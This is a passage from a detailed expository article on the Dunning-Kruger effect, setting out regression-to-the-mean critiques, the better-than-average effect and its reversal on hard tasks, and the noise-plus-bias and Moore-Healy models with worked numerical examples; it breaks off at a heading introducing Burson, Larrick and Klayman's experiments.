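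Without the correction, the figure was −0.77, so luck in the exam grades accounted for only roughly a fifth of the apparent relationship between grades and overestimation. The method assumes that luck in the first-year grades is unrelated to luck on the exam, which is plausible because students had received the last of those grades eight months earlier. Good luck in the first year might also have made some students more confident, but this would make the corrected relationship look weaker than it is.

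Feld and colleagues concluded that unskilled students are more overconfident than skilled ones, but this does not mean that unskilled students are worse at judging themselves. A figure of −0.60 means that students' predictions rose by only 0.4 grade points for each additional point of skill. This would be expected if all students had only a vague idea of how well they would do and predicted grades close to the class average. The second measure removes the luck in the exam grades but not the students' ignorance, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

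The finding also concerns grades, not rank. The students estimated their percentiles too, but the researchers left these answers out because errors in a percentile depend on where a person ranks. For example, bad luck can hardly lower the rank of someone already near the bottom.

### Whether the pattern is "autocorrelation"

Some critics go further and say that the pattern is a mathematical illusion. The economist Blair Fix made this argument in a widely read blog post, *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (Economics from the Top Down, 2022). He calls a person's test score *x* and their estimate *y*. A quartile plot invites readers to look at the gap between the two, *y* − *x*, and to see how it changes with *x*. Since *x* is on both sides of the comparison, Fix argues, the two will be correlated even if the data are meaningless. (Statisticians normally use "autocorrelation" for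 something else, the correlation of a series of measurements with its own earlier values.)

Fix illustrated this with an imaginary experiment in which 1,000 people take a test and assess themselves, with both the scores and the self-assessments generated at random. A graph of one against the other shows no relationship. But the gap (self-assessment minus score) falls steeply as the score rises, and the quartile plot shows a larger effect than Kruger and Dunning's.

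The algebra is correct. If scores and estimates are equally spread out and correlate at *r*, the correlation between the score and the gap (estimate minus score) is −√((1 − *r*)/2). This is −0.71 for random numbers, where *r* is 0, and −0.59 when *r* is 0.3.

But the result depends on *r*, which is a fact about people. If everyone knew their score exactly, or if everyone guessed exactly 10 points too high, the gap would be the same for everyone and there would be no pattern. Having *x* on both sides therefore does not guarantee a correlation, and an experiment could fail to find one.

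Fix's random numbers represent people who have no idea how they did. Someone who did better than only 5% of the others is as likely to guess the 90th percentile as the 10th. It would be very surprising if people who had just taken a test guessed this way, and it is hard to see why that would have "nothing to do with human psychology", as he puts it. His simulation, in which nobody has any insight, does show that poor performers need not have less insight than good ones for the pattern to appear.

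The McGill University article makes a similar argument with a coin. According to the article, comparing people's calls with a computer's random ones would reveal any tendency to call heads, and a psychological effect is not real if random noise can reproduce it. The comparison works for coins because nobody can know how a coin will land, so random calls are as good as any. But people who have just taken a test have information about how they did, so we would expect them to guess randomly only if they failed to use that information or if it was worthless.

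Ackerman, Beier and Bowen published a more realistic simulation in 2002, which Replication Index describes. They generated scores and self-reports for 500 imaginary people, all with the same weak self-knowledge. The correlation between scores and self-reports was 0.19, the figure from Kruger and Dunning's grammar study. The bottom quarter scored an average of 1.22 standard deviations below the mean but rated themselves only 0.21 below. The top quarter scored an average of 1.36 above the mean but rated themselves only 0.27 above. The errors at the two ends were about equally large because the simulation did not include a general tendency to guess high.

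In a 2011 passage that Replication Index also quotes, Dunning answered such arguments by saying that calling the pattern a regression effect only relabels it, and that someone still has to explain why people's estimates are so weakly related to their performance. Replication Index replies that people's uncertainty about their performance is enough to explain this, and that poor performers need not be any more uncertain than others. These positions are compatible, because regression explains why low scorers overestimate themselves when people know little about their standing, but not why people know so little. *Regressive Judgment*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, argues that psychologists have been wrong to treat regression only as a nuisance, since it can also help to explain how people judge.

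Fix also cites a study by Edward Nuhfer and colleagues that avoids using the test score twice. They gave more than a thousand people, from first-year students to professors, a science literacy test and a detailed self-assessment, and grouped them by academic rank instead of by score. The average error was close to zero in every group, though professors' errors varied less than students'. This is good evidence that beginners are not always overconfident, but weaker evidence about poor performers, because a first-year class includes both very strong and very weak science students, whose errors could cancel out. The detailed self-assessment may also have helped people judge themselves better than a single guess would have.

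### The exchange in *The Psychologist*

In 2022 the two sides debated each other in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. McIntosh and Della Sala argued first that the pattern is not good evidence for the dual-burden account, because regression and a general tendency to guess high are enough to produce it. They added that in their own experiments, less accurate people did monitor their performance less well, but this did not cause their overestimates.

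Dunning replied that they had ignored research that contradicted them. He pointed out that Feld and his colleagues had avoided the double use of the test score and still found the effect, and that the effect had also remained when Dunning's own team corrected for unreliable tests. He also cited a study by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, which had over 3,500 participants in each of two experiments. The statistical model that best fitted the errors in that study assumed that poor performers were worse at judging their answers.

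He also gave examples that he thought regression could not explain. In a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed the assessment. Only 3 of those 36 realised it before they saw a video of their performance, and only 17 did afterwards. These figures alone don't show that the weaker students were worse judges of their performance. If all 95 students had assumed they had passed, the 36 who failed would have been wrong and the 59 who passed would have been right, even though both groups had the same insight. One would also need to know how many of those who passed thought they had failed.

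In their rejoinder, *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), McIntosh and Della Sala said they had never denied that the pattern exists. They agreed that using the score twice was only part of the problem. That was why they had illustrated regression with height and weight, which researchers can measure very precisely and without using either measurement twice. The pattern that remains in the study by Feld and his colleagues could therefore be regression of the same kind.

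They also wrote that, in the model of Jansen and his colleagues, assuming that poor performers had less insight improved the fit only slightly, and mainly for people at the extremes of ability. In a quartile plot, the predictions with and without that assumption looked the same. They called some of Dunning's other examples circular. He had cited a survey in which people who endorsed myths about autism also knew the least about it, but if the knowledge test included some of the same myths, the survey had measured the same thing twice.

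The two sides agreed about one kind of case. Dunning described a study in which people calculated what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% interest, compounded annually. The answer is £265, but some people add £5 a year and get £200. They are confident because they are following a rule, while people without a rule are more aware that they don't know. McIntosh and Della Sala accepted that people can become genuinely overconfident by using a wrong rule they believe is right. They also expected that better measures would often show that the poorest performers were the least able to tell their successes from their failures, but added that this alone would not make them overconfident.

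## Why people feel above average on easy tasks and below average on hard ones

Regression can explain the lopsided errors in Kruger and Dunning's studies only if people also generally overestimate how they compare with others. This tendency reverses on difficult tasks, where most people guess that they are worse than average. The traditional explanation for guessing high, that people like to think well of themselves, doesn't account for the reversal. In Burson, Larrick and Klayman's noise-plus-bias model, the bias is this tendency to guess high or low depending on the task's difficulty.

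### Kruger's eight abilities

Justin Kruger demonstrated the reversal in *Lake Wobegon Be Gone!*, published in 1999, the same year as his paper with Dunning. The title refers to a fictional American town where all the children are above average. In the first study, 37 Cornell students estimated their percentile among their classmates for eight abilities. Kruger counted an ability as difficult if a separate group of 39 people had rated their own skill at it as low.

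Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with American online workers, 240 of whom rated the original eight abilities. The table shows the average percentile estimates from both studies.

| Ability | Difficulty in 1999 (1 to 10) | Percentile estimate, Kruger | Percentile estimate, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer mouse | 3.1 | 58.8 | 71.2 |
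| Driving | 3.6 | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 3.9 | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 4.3 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 6.1 | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 7.1 | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 8.3 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 8.7 | 24.8 | 40.7 |

Kruger's students rated themselves, on average, about 15 points too high for driving and about 25 points too low for programming, compared with a true average of about 50. Only the estimates for telling jokes were too close to 50 to count as biased in either study.

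Kruger's measure of difficulty is a little circular, because it shows only that people place themselves low on abilities at which others also feel unskilled. Korbmacher and colleagues asked participants directly how difficult each of the eight abilities was, and still found a strong negative correlation (−0.85) between difficulty and how high people placed themselves. Saving money was an exception, because participants rated it harder than telling jokes but placed themselves at the 63rd percentile for it.

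The researchers also asked two other groups to rate themselves on easier or harder versions of the same abilities. One group rated their ability to drive an automatic car in their own country, and the other their ability to drive a manual car in a country where people drive on the opposite side of the road. The first group placed themselves at the 66th percentile on average and the second at the 41st. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, this is better evidence that difficulty itself changes the estimates.

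Moore and Healy mention a more extreme case, in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student on a quiz about the native plants of the Amazon. Ties aside, one of the two has to win, so the average should have been 50%.

In *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments*, a review of research on the better-than-average effect, Chambers and Windschitl note that most explanations had assumed a motive such as the wish to feel superior. They argue that the limits of how people process information are enough to produce the effect, though they don't rule motives out. A wish to feel superior could still raise everyone's estimates somewhat on every task, but it can't explain why the estimates fall below 50 on hard ones, such as juggling.

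### Neglecting other people's performance

Kruger proposed that people start from how well they do in absolute terms and adjust too little for how well everyone else does. When a student compares her juggling with her classmates', she thinks first of how terrible she is at it, so she starts with a low percentile. Nearly all her classmates are terrible too, so she should raise her estimate a lot, but she raises it only a little. With driving, she starts with a high estimate and doesn't lower it enough.

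Kruger offered two kinds of evidence. In another experiment, the bias grew when people had to keep something else in mind, which would leave them less attention for the adjustment. He also asked the students to rate their own skill and their classmates' skill separately, and calculated how strongly each rating predicted their percentile estimates. For juggling, the weight was 0.89 for their own skill and −0.16 for their classmates'. For driving, the weights were 0.89 and −0.25. Someone who considered both equally would presumably have weights of equal size and opposite sign.

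Moore and Small (2007) showed in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* that this reasoning about the weights is mistaken. Suppose everyone in a class knows their own height and the class average, which is 170 cm. When they say how much taller or shorter than average they are, their answers will vary only with their own heights. The class average will have no statistical weight because everyone gave the same figure for it, so the students will look as if they ignored it, although they all used it correctly.

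A fairer test compares the actual weights with those a perfect judge would use. In a quiz experiment, Moore and Small calculated that participants should weigh other people's performance about 80% as heavily as their own. Participants weighed it 74% as heavily when they said how many points above or below another person they had scored, but only 39% as heavily when they rated themselves on a scale from "well below average" to "well above average". People therefore do seem to neglect other people's performance, but much more when the question is vague.

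### Confusing "good" with "better than average"

Don Moore proposed a simpler reason why vague questions produce larger errors. A student who got nine out of ten on an easy quiz knows she did well. If she is asked to rate herself from "well below average" to "well above average", her answer may partly reflect how well she did, even if she realises that everybody else did well too. Moore (2007) tested this in *When good = better than average* by asking for the same comparison in vague and precise forms.

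In the first experiment, 139 students took either an easy trivia quiz, with an average score of 8.9 out of 10, or a hard one, with an average of 2.0. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant average, those who took the easy quiz rated themselves 5.0 and those who took the hard one 3.3. Quiz difficulty explained 29% of the variation in these ratings but only 14% of the variation in percentile estimates. The ratings also correlated more strongly with students' scores (0.66) than with their actual percentiles (0.46), although students were asked to compare themselves with others.

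All the students had received some accurate feedback, and some had seen ten other people's scores. This did not reliably reduce the bias, which suggests that ignorance of others' scores was not the only cause. Moore concluded that the feedback had been too weak, because other studies had found that such information helps.

The last experiment removed both vanity and ignorance as possible causes by having people compare two strangers whose scores they knew. Moore showed 114 people scores of either 8 and 9 on an easy quiz or 1 and 2 on a hard one, and asked how each stranger had done compared with the other. One stranger did better by exactly as much as the other did worse, so the two ratings should average 4 on a seven-point scale. With the labels "much worse", "same" and "much better", they averaged 4.27 for the easy quiz and 3.96 for the hard one. With the labels "3 points worse", "same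 score" and "3 points better", they averaged 4.03 and 3.97, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

People could evidently make the comparison correctly, so the confusion arose when they had to turn it into a vague rating. But the effect was small, and Moore did not present it as the only cause. Such confusion also doesn't explain Kruger and Dunning's results well, because they asked for percentiles, which have a definite meaning. Even in the first of these experiments, percentile estimates averaged 59 for the easy quiz and 40 for the hard one, a difference that confusion about labels can't easily explain.

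### Knowing less about others than about oneself

People may also be wrong about how well others did. Moore and Small give the example of someone who knew every answer on a test. She can be fairly sure of her own score, and her success suggests that the test was easy. But it would be surprising if everyone else also got a perfect score, so she sensibly concludes that she did better than most. Someone who knew none of the answers can similarly conclude that others probably did a little better. If the test was easy or hard for everybody, most people will reach the same conclusion about themselves, and many of them will be wrong.

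This explanation predicts that the bias will appear even when people estimate their own score and someone else's separately. Kruger's explanation doesn't, because it concerns how people combine the two estimates, not how they make them. Moore and Small gave 255 people a ten-question quiz that was either easy or hard. On the hard quiz, where the average score was 1.39, participants thought they had got 2.62 right and another person 3.54. On the easy quiz, where the average was 8.53, they estimated 8.26 for themselves and 8.05 for the other person, though this smaller difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

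These separate estimates accounted for most of the bias in direct comparisons. Quiz difficulty explained 15% of the variation in how many points participants thought they had scored above or below the other person. Once Moore and Small allowed for the separate estimates, difficulty explained only 4%. Neglect or confusion may account for some of that remaining effect.

They also varied how much people knew about their own and others' performance. People's comparisons became more biased when they had better information about their own performance and less biased when they had better information about others' performance. If people mostly ignored others' performance, telling them about it should have made little difference. In another experiment, participants compared two other people, and the researchers varied how much participants knew about each person and how prominent each one was. Knowledge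 had the stronger influence, so the bias does not depend on anything special about the self.

Prominence did matter somewhat. The effect of difficulty was stronger when participants compared themselves with a "typical" quiz-taker than with someone in the next seat whose hand they had just shaken. Chambers and Windschitl also report that studies have tended to find more bias when people compare themselves with others directly than when they rate themselves and others separately. This again suggests that lack of information is not the whole explanation.

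### Moore and Healy's model

Moore and Healy turned the argument about information into a mathematical model. They write person *i*'s score on a quiz as

*X*ᵢ = *S* + *L*ᵢ.

Here *S* is the average score on the quiz, which is high if the quiz is easy, and *L*ᵢ is how far the person scores above or below that average because of skill or luck. Before the quiz, she expects *S* to be *m*, with variance *v*_S, which measures her uncertainty. She expects *L*ᵢ to be zero for everyone, with variance *v*_L. She therefore predicts the same score for herself and for others.

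After the quiz, she has a feeling about how she did, *y*, which equals her real score plus a random error with variance *v*_E. Her best estimate of her own score lies between her earlier expectation and this feeling:

estimate of own score = *αm* + (1 − *α*)*y*, where *α* = *v*_E / (*v*_S + *v*_L + *v*_E).

The same feeling also tells her something about other people's scores, because a quiz that seemed easy to her was probably easy for them. Her best estimate of another person's score is

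estimate of other's score = *βm* + (1 − *β*)*y*, where *β* = (*v*_L + *v*_E) / (*v*_S + *v*_L + *v*_E).

The second weight, *β*, is larger than *α* because part of her result may reflect her own skill or luck, which gives her no information about anyone else. Her beliefs about others therefore stay closer to what she expected before the quiz.

(The published article has *v*_L + *v*_E at the top of the first fraction too. This must be a slip, since someone whose feeling contained no error would then still misjudge her score, and Moore and Healy say that she would not. They give the second weight only for someone who already knows her own score, in which case *v*_E is zero.)

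Suppose Maya expects a score of 5 on a ten-question quiz, and that *v*_S is 2 while *v*_L and *v*_E are both 1. Then *α* is 1/4 and *β* is 1/2. Suppose also that her feeling about how she scored is accurate. If she scores 9, she will estimate her own score as 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 9 = 8, and other people's as 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 9 = 7. If she scores 2, she will estimate 2.75 for herself and 3.5 for others.

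Now suppose Maya is a typical student, so her score equals other people's average. Her overplacement, measured here in points, is the lead she thinks she has over others minus her real lead, which is zero.

| Quiz | Maya's score and the average | Her estimate for herself | Her estimate for others | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 | 7 | −1 | +1 |
| Hard | 2 | 2.75 | 3.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 |

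On the easy quiz, she underestimates her score but thinks she beat the others. On the hard quiz, she overestimates her score but thinks the others beat her. So as difficulty increases, overestimation increases and overplacement decreases. The two errors are the same size in each row only because of the variances chosen for the example.

"Easy" here means easier than expected. If Maya had expected 9 on the first quiz, she would have made neither error. The model requires only that people's beliefs end up somewhere between what they expected and what they have learned, so they don't have to calculate perfectly. It describes how a typical person responds to quizzes of different difficulty, but applying it to strong and weak students on the same quiz takes further assumptions.

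### Eighteen quizzes

To test the model, Moore and Healy had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 quizzes of ten questions each. The quizzes covered six subjects, including science, sport and music, with one easy, one medium and one hard quiz on each. Before and after each quiz, the students estimated the probability of each score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. They earned money for accurate predictions as well as for doing well on the quizzes.

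| Quizzes | Average score | Average estimate of own score | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

Overestimation and overplacement both changed with difficulty as the model predicts. Across the 18 quizzes, the correlation between them was −0.64. Among students taking the same quiz, it was 0.29, partly because both errors are calculated by subtracting the student's actual score.

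Before the quizzes, students expected an average of 5.36 points both for themselves and for the other person, so they did not start out feeling superior, even though the advertisement for the study had probably attracted people who liked trivia. Their later estimates also changed as the model predicts. Each extra question a student got right raised her estimate of her own score by 0.86 points, but her estimate of the other person's by only 0.31. Her expectations before the quiz influenced her estimate of the other person's score more than her estimate of her own.

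The model predicted that the students' estimates would be most accurate for quizzes with an average score near 5.36, the score the students had expected, but the estimates were most accurate at around 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people know more about how they did on easy quizzes than on hard ones. Someone asked for the capital of the United States knows that she got it right, but someone who guesses at the best-selling album of all time can't be sure. The model instead assumes that people's feelings about their scores are equally accurate on every quiz.

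Practice did not remove the errors, although the students learned their own score, the other person's score and their percentile after every round. Every block of three rounds contained one quiz of each difficulty in random order, so the students could rarely know how hard the next quiz would be and had good reason to keep expecting a middling score.

The model may also explain some beliefs outside the laboratory. Moore and Healy cite research in which smokers overestimated their chance of getting lung cancer but thought they were at less risk than other smokers. If people overestimate a small risk because they know little about it, they should overestimate it even more for others, about whom they know less. Similarly, new drivers tend to rate themselves below average and experienced drivers above average. The model does not cover every influence on confidence. Moore and Healy accept that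 motives also have an effect, for instance when people become less optimistic about a test as it approaches.

### When feeling better than others goes with overconfidence

Many researchers have treated people's belief that they are better than average as a sign of overconfidence. That seems wrong if overestimation and overplacement move in opposite directions. But Larrick, Burson and Soll (2005), in *Social Comparison and Confidence*, found that this belief and overconfidence often go together, and worked out when they don't.

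They used two groups, 40 students in Chicago and 35 in Michigan. The Chicago data come from one of Burson, Larrick and Klayman's experiments, so the two papers are not fully independent. Each group answered ten sets of ten questions, two sets on each of five topics. For one topic, they estimated the years in which writers had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. An answer counted as correct if it was within 30 years of the truth in the easy version, or within 5 in the hard version. After each answer, the students gave the probability that it was close enough, and after each set they estimated their percentile. Overconfidence was their average confidence minus the percentage they got right.

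When difficulty stayed the same, people were more overconfident when they rated themselves higher relative to others. After allowing for differences between topics and between individuals, Larrick and colleagues found that each 10-point increase in the percentile estimate was associated with about 4 more points of overconfidence. They argue that people base both judgements on how competent they feel at a topic, and that this feeling is only weakly related to how many answers they get right. Personality was a poor explanation, since measures of self-esteem and narcissism did not reliably predict either judgement.

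On harder versions of the same topic, the students placed themselves lower relative to others but were more overconfident. This happened for all ten topics.

| Group and version | Percentile estimate | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, easy | 40 | 53% | 70% | −17 |
| Chicago, hard | 32 | 22% | 21% | +1 |
| Michigan, easy | 56 | 66% | 57% | +9 |
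| Michigan, hard | 51 | 54% | 26% | +28 |

The Chicago students placed themselves below average even on the easy versions, where they got 70% of the answers right. Their topics included hockey results and the wealth of billionaires, which probably felt obscure even when the marking was generous. How hard a task feels can therefore affect how people rank themselves more than how many answers they get right.

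The reversal follows from a simple formula. Let *p* be people's percentile estimates, *c* their confidence and *a* their accuracy. Overconfidence is *c* − *a*, and it rises with *p* if

*r*_pc × *s*_c > *r*_pa × *s*_a,

where *r* is the correlation between two of these measures and *s* is how widely a measure varies. Among people answering the same questions, percentile estimates are closely related to confidence but only weakly to accuracy, so the left side is larger. Between the easy and hard versions of a topic, all three measures rise and fall together. Both correlations are then close to 1, and the result depends on whether confidence or accuracy changes more. In Chicago, accuracy was 49 points higher on the easy versions and confidence only 31 points higher. In Michigan, the differences were 31 and 11 points.

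A change that affected confidence more than accuracy should therefore not produce the reversal. Larrick and colleagues cite a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which people became more confident in their forecasts, but not more accurate, as they received more information about a case. They expect that such extra information would increase both overconfidence and the feeling of being better than others, but they did not test this.

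## The noise-plus-bias model and its predictions

In *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, Krueger and Mueller explained the Dunning-Kruger pattern by regression to the mean together with a general tendency to guess high, which they called the better-than-average heuristic. Burson, Larrick and Klayman's noise-plus-bias model keeps the regression but lets the bias be upward when a task seems easy and downward when it seems hard. On a hard enough task, the best performers should therefore misjudge their standing the most.

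### Why difficulty matters to the dispute

Burson and her colleagues argued that earlier studies could not separate the two explanations because they used only tasks on which people overrated themselves. Kruger and Dunning, for example, found that students at the 12th percentile put themselves at the 62nd. This would happen if poor performers could not see their mistakes, but also if nearly everyone guessed somewhere in the 60s, whatever their score. In the second case, the top students would look fairly accurate because they were well above average.

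A task that makes most people guess low is more informative. If nearly everyone guesses a percentile in the 30s, low scorers will be nearly right and high scorers will guess far too low. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning calls this a "flip" of the usual pattern.

However, Kruger and Dunning's own tasks were not obviously easy. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, which Kruger and Dunning co-wrote, that students had on average answered only 66% of the grammar questions and 49% of the card puzzles correctly. The bottom quarter had solved about 3% of the card puzzles and still greatly overestimated their rank.

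The objection is weaker than it looks, because the bias in the model depends on how hard a task seems, not on how many answers people get right. The bottom quarter thought they had solved more than half of the card puzzles, so the puzzles probably did not seem very hard to them. But this reply could make the model impossible to refute, because if high estimates are the only evidence that a task seemed easy, any overestimate will fit. To test the model, researchers need to make a task harder, or ask people separately how hard it was, and predict beforehand which way the estimates will move.

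### The equations and the simulation

In the appendix to their paper, Burson and her colleagues expressed the model as two equations. A person's score on a test is

*P*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + *U*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is person *i*'s ability at the task and *U*ᵢ is her luck on that occasion. Her estimate of her score is

*E*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + *J*ᵢ + *b*.

Here *J*ᵢ is her judgement error, which is random and as likely to be positive as negative, and *b* is the bias. The bias has no subscript because it depends on the task and is the same for everyone. Luck affects the score but not the estimate, so people in this model are unaware of their luck. Nothing in the second equation makes unskilled people's judgement errors larger than skilled people's.

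They then simulated 1,000 people. They kept luck small enough that the test was fairly reliable, with a correlation of about 0.80, and made judgement error large enough that people had only a weak idea of how they had done, with a correlation of about 0.35. The bias raised estimates by 25 percentile points for an easy task and lowered them by 25 for a hard one.

A rough calculation can separate the effects of luck and judgement error. Suppose scores correlate at 0.80 from one sitting of a test to the next, estimates correlate with scores at 0.35, and everything follows a bell curve. If luck were the only source of noise, someone who scored at the 12th percentile would typically guess about the 15th. With judgement error as well, she would typically guess about the 34th. Most of the regression therefore comes from people not knowing how they did, so a more reliable test would hardly reduce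 the regression.

On the easy task, an upward bias of 25 points raises the typical guess of someone at the 12th percentile from the 34th percentile to the 59th, which is 47 points too high. On the hard task, a downward bias of 25 points lowers the same guess from the 34th to the 9th, which is only 3 points too low. Someone at the 88th percentile is more accurate on the easy task, where she would typically guess the 91st percentile. On the hard task she would typically guess the 41st, which is 47 points too low.

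### One line at three heights

The predictions are easier to see if a single straight line stands in for the simulation. Suppose people's average percentile estimates follow the rule

estimate = 50 + *b* + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50).

The 0.2 represents the noise: someone who ranks 10 percentile points higher than another person guesses, on average, only 2 points higher. McIntosh and colleagues describe the same idea as noisy guesses that regress towards a common default, here 50 + *b*. The table shows the results for three tasks that differ only in their bias.

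| How the task seems | Bias (*b*) | Estimate at the 12th percentile | Error | Estimate at the 88th percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +15 | 57 | +45 | 73 | −15 |
| Neither easy nor hard | 0 | 42 | +30 | 58 | −30 |
| Hard | −15 | 27 | +15 | 43 | −45 |

The easy task produces the familiar pattern, in which people at the 12th percentile misjudge their standing by three times as much as people at the 88th. The hard task reverses that ratio, and on a task that seems neither easy nor hard, both groups are equally wrong. But on all three tasks, the people at the 88th percentile place themselves about 15 points above the people at the 12th, so people are equally good at telling a strong performance from a weak one.

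Which performers judge themselves correctly also depends on the task. The average error is zero at about the 69th percentile on the easy task, the 50th on the neutral one and the 31st on the hard one. A researcher who used only the easy task might conclude that fairly good performers judge themselves best, and one who used only the hard task might conclude that fairly poor performers do.

On a quartile plot, the three tasks give parallel lines if they are equally noisy, because difficulty shifts everyone's estimates by the same amount. A harder test may also be noisier, as Krueger and Mueller's was, which would flatten its line. The limits of the percentile scale can also bend the lines.

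### The equation for the unskilled-unaware hypothesis

Burson and her colleagues also wrote an equation for Kruger and Dunning's explanation, in which both the judgement error and the bias shrink as ability rises. It can be written as

*E*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ × (*J*ᵢ + *b*),

where *k*ᵢ is large for people with little ability and small for people with a lot. Skilled people can see how well they did, so they make small errors and the apparent difficulty of the task hardly influences them. Unskilled people have less to go on, and the same impression of difficulty moves their estimates much further.

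To compare this with the straight-line example, suppose the errors in the last table shrink in proportion to rank, so that people at the 12th percentile keep 88% of their error and people at the 88th keep 12%.

| How the task seems | Estimate at the 12th percentile | Error | Estimate at the 88th percentile | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 52 | +40 | 86 | −2 |
| Neither easy nor hard | 39 | +27 | 84 | −4 |
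| Hard | 26 | +14 | 83 | −5 |

The lines for the three tasks now converge, from about 26 points apart at the 12th percentile to less than 4 points apart at the 88th. Individual guesses should also be widely scattered among low scorers and close together among high scorers, whereas the noise-plus-bias model predicts about the same scatter at every level of skill.

The distance between the lines is a better test than the size of the errors on a single hard task. If the bias in this example were −30 instead of −15, people at the 12th percentile would on average be almost exactly right and people at the 88th would be 7 points too low. The low scorers would look more accurate, even though their judgement is much worse in the equation, because the downward bias would happen to cancel their tendency to guess too high. A small reversal is therefore compatible with either explanation. The unskilled-unaware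 hypothesis is much harder to reconcile with high scorers lowering their estimates as much as low scorers do when a task becomes harder.

The equation is also stricter than the hypothesis Kruger and Dunning proposed. They expected top performers to misjudge their classmates, but the equation leaves this out because it gives skilled people almost no error. A defender could add an error in judging other people that affects everyone. Task difficulty might then shift high scorers' percentile estimates even if they judged their own work well.

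It is also hard to decide what counts as the bias. The noise-plus-bias model assumes that a task seems about equally easy or hard to everyone. But if a student uses a wrong rule on the card puzzles without noticing, the puzzles may seem easy to her because she lacks the skill to solve them. Her impression of ease would then result from the process Kruger and Dunning described. Varying a task's difficulty can show that difficulty influences people's estimates, but researchers also need to check whether it influences skilled and unskilled people equally.

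### When the two models look alike

Burson and her colleagues acknowledged that the two models are hard to tell apart under other settings. For example, if skilled people's errors are only a tenth smaller, the lines for the easy and hard tasks would be 30 points apart in the bottom quarter and 27 in the top. If each quarter contains 20 people whose guesses typically differ from their group's average by 20 points, chance will typically move each group's average by 4 or 5 points, which is more than the difference between the models' predictions. An experiment of that size could count against a strong version of the unskilled-unaware hypothesis but not a weak one.

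Another approach is to look at the shape of the line for a single task. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths built two models of how people estimate their scores. Both include ε, the probability that a person is wrong about whether she answered a question correctly. If ε is 0, she always knows, and if it is 0.5, her judgment is no better than chance. In the first model ε is the same for everyone, and in the second it falls as the score rises. In one example of the second model, a person with no correct answers would misjudge 40% of her answers and a person with a perfect score would misjudge 10%.

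In simulations of a ten-question test, Jansen and colleagues found that changing people's initial opinion of their ability moved the line of estimates up or down, while a larger ε made it flatter. With the same ε for everyone, the model could produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern if people started out optimistic, but if they started out pessimistic, all but the lowest scorers underestimated themselves. The reversal that Burson and her colleagues predicted therefore does not depend on their particular equations.

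If low scorers have a larger ε, the line should be flatter among them than among high scorers, so it should curve. Four quartile averages are too coarse to show such a curve reliably, which is one reason Jansen and colleagues repeated Kruger and Dunning's experiments with thousands of participants.

### Accuracy without insight

Low scorers can judge their rank fairly accurately on a hard task without having insight into their performance. In the straight-line example, people at the 12th percentile guess the 27th on the hard task, which is fairly close. But if they had scored at the 88th percentile, they would have guessed only the 43rd. They are nearly right because most people guess low on that task and they are near the bottom. Similarly, high scorers are nearly right on an easy task because most people guess high on it and they are near the top.

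A harder task lowers everyone's estimates by the same amount. This makes low scorers more accurate, because they were guessing too high, and high scorers less accurate, because they were already guessing too low. High scorers' large errors on a hard task likewise don't mean that skill makes people worse at judging themselves.

The model also does not require skill and metacognition to be completely unrelated. Ehrlinger and colleagues summarised their critics as holding that top and bottom performers do not differ in their ability to judge their performance. The equations do make that assumption, but Burson and her colleagues allowed that there could be some link between skill and metacognition. They claimed that noise and a shared bias can produce the lopsided errors without such a link, so the errors alone are poor evidence for it. If skilled people were slightly better judges, the lines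 for easy and hard tasks would be slightly closer together at the top, and task difficulty could still determine which group looked unaware.

### Estimates of scores

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Dunning objected that the argument about difficulty applies only to comparisons with other people. If people go wrong when they convert how easy or hard a task felt into a percentile, he reasoned, they should still estimate their raw scores correctly. He reported that bottom performers also greatly overestimate their raw scores, while top performers do not consistently overestimate or underestimate theirs. Ehrlinger and colleagues also noted that Burson and her colleagues had said little about raw-score estimates, whereas Kruger and Dunning's explanation clearly predicts that poor performers will overestimate themselves on any measure.

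The model can fairly be criticised for mainly explaining errors about rank, but that doesn't mean people would estimate their raw scores accurately. Estimates of scores also regress towards a typical guess, and the errors will be lopsided if that guess is too high or too low.

Suppose that students average 8 out of 20 on a hard test and that their estimates follow the rule

estimated score = 10 + 0.5 × (actual score − 8).

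A student who scored 4 would guess 8, and a student who scored 12 would guess 12. The low scorer overestimates her score by 4 points and the high scorer is right, as in the results Dunning described. Yet the rule gives both students the same imperfect self-knowledge and the same upward bias of 2 points.

The biases for scores and ranks can also go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy's students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but thought that others had beaten them. On a hard test, low scorers could therefore greatly overestimate their scores but judge their rank almost correctly, while high scorers could judge their scores correctly but greatly underestimate their rank. This extension needs a separate bias for each kind of estimate, so it is less simple than the model that Burson and her colleagues proposed and can fit more possible results.

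## The three experiments of Burson, Larrick and Klayman

Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested their model by making tasks harder and checking whether the best performers then misjudged their rank the most. They reported three experiments in *Skilled or unskilled, but still unaware of it* (2006). In each, students at the University of Chicago estimated their percentile on a task that came in easier and harder versions. The figures here come from the working paper of December 2005.

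### A quiz about the university

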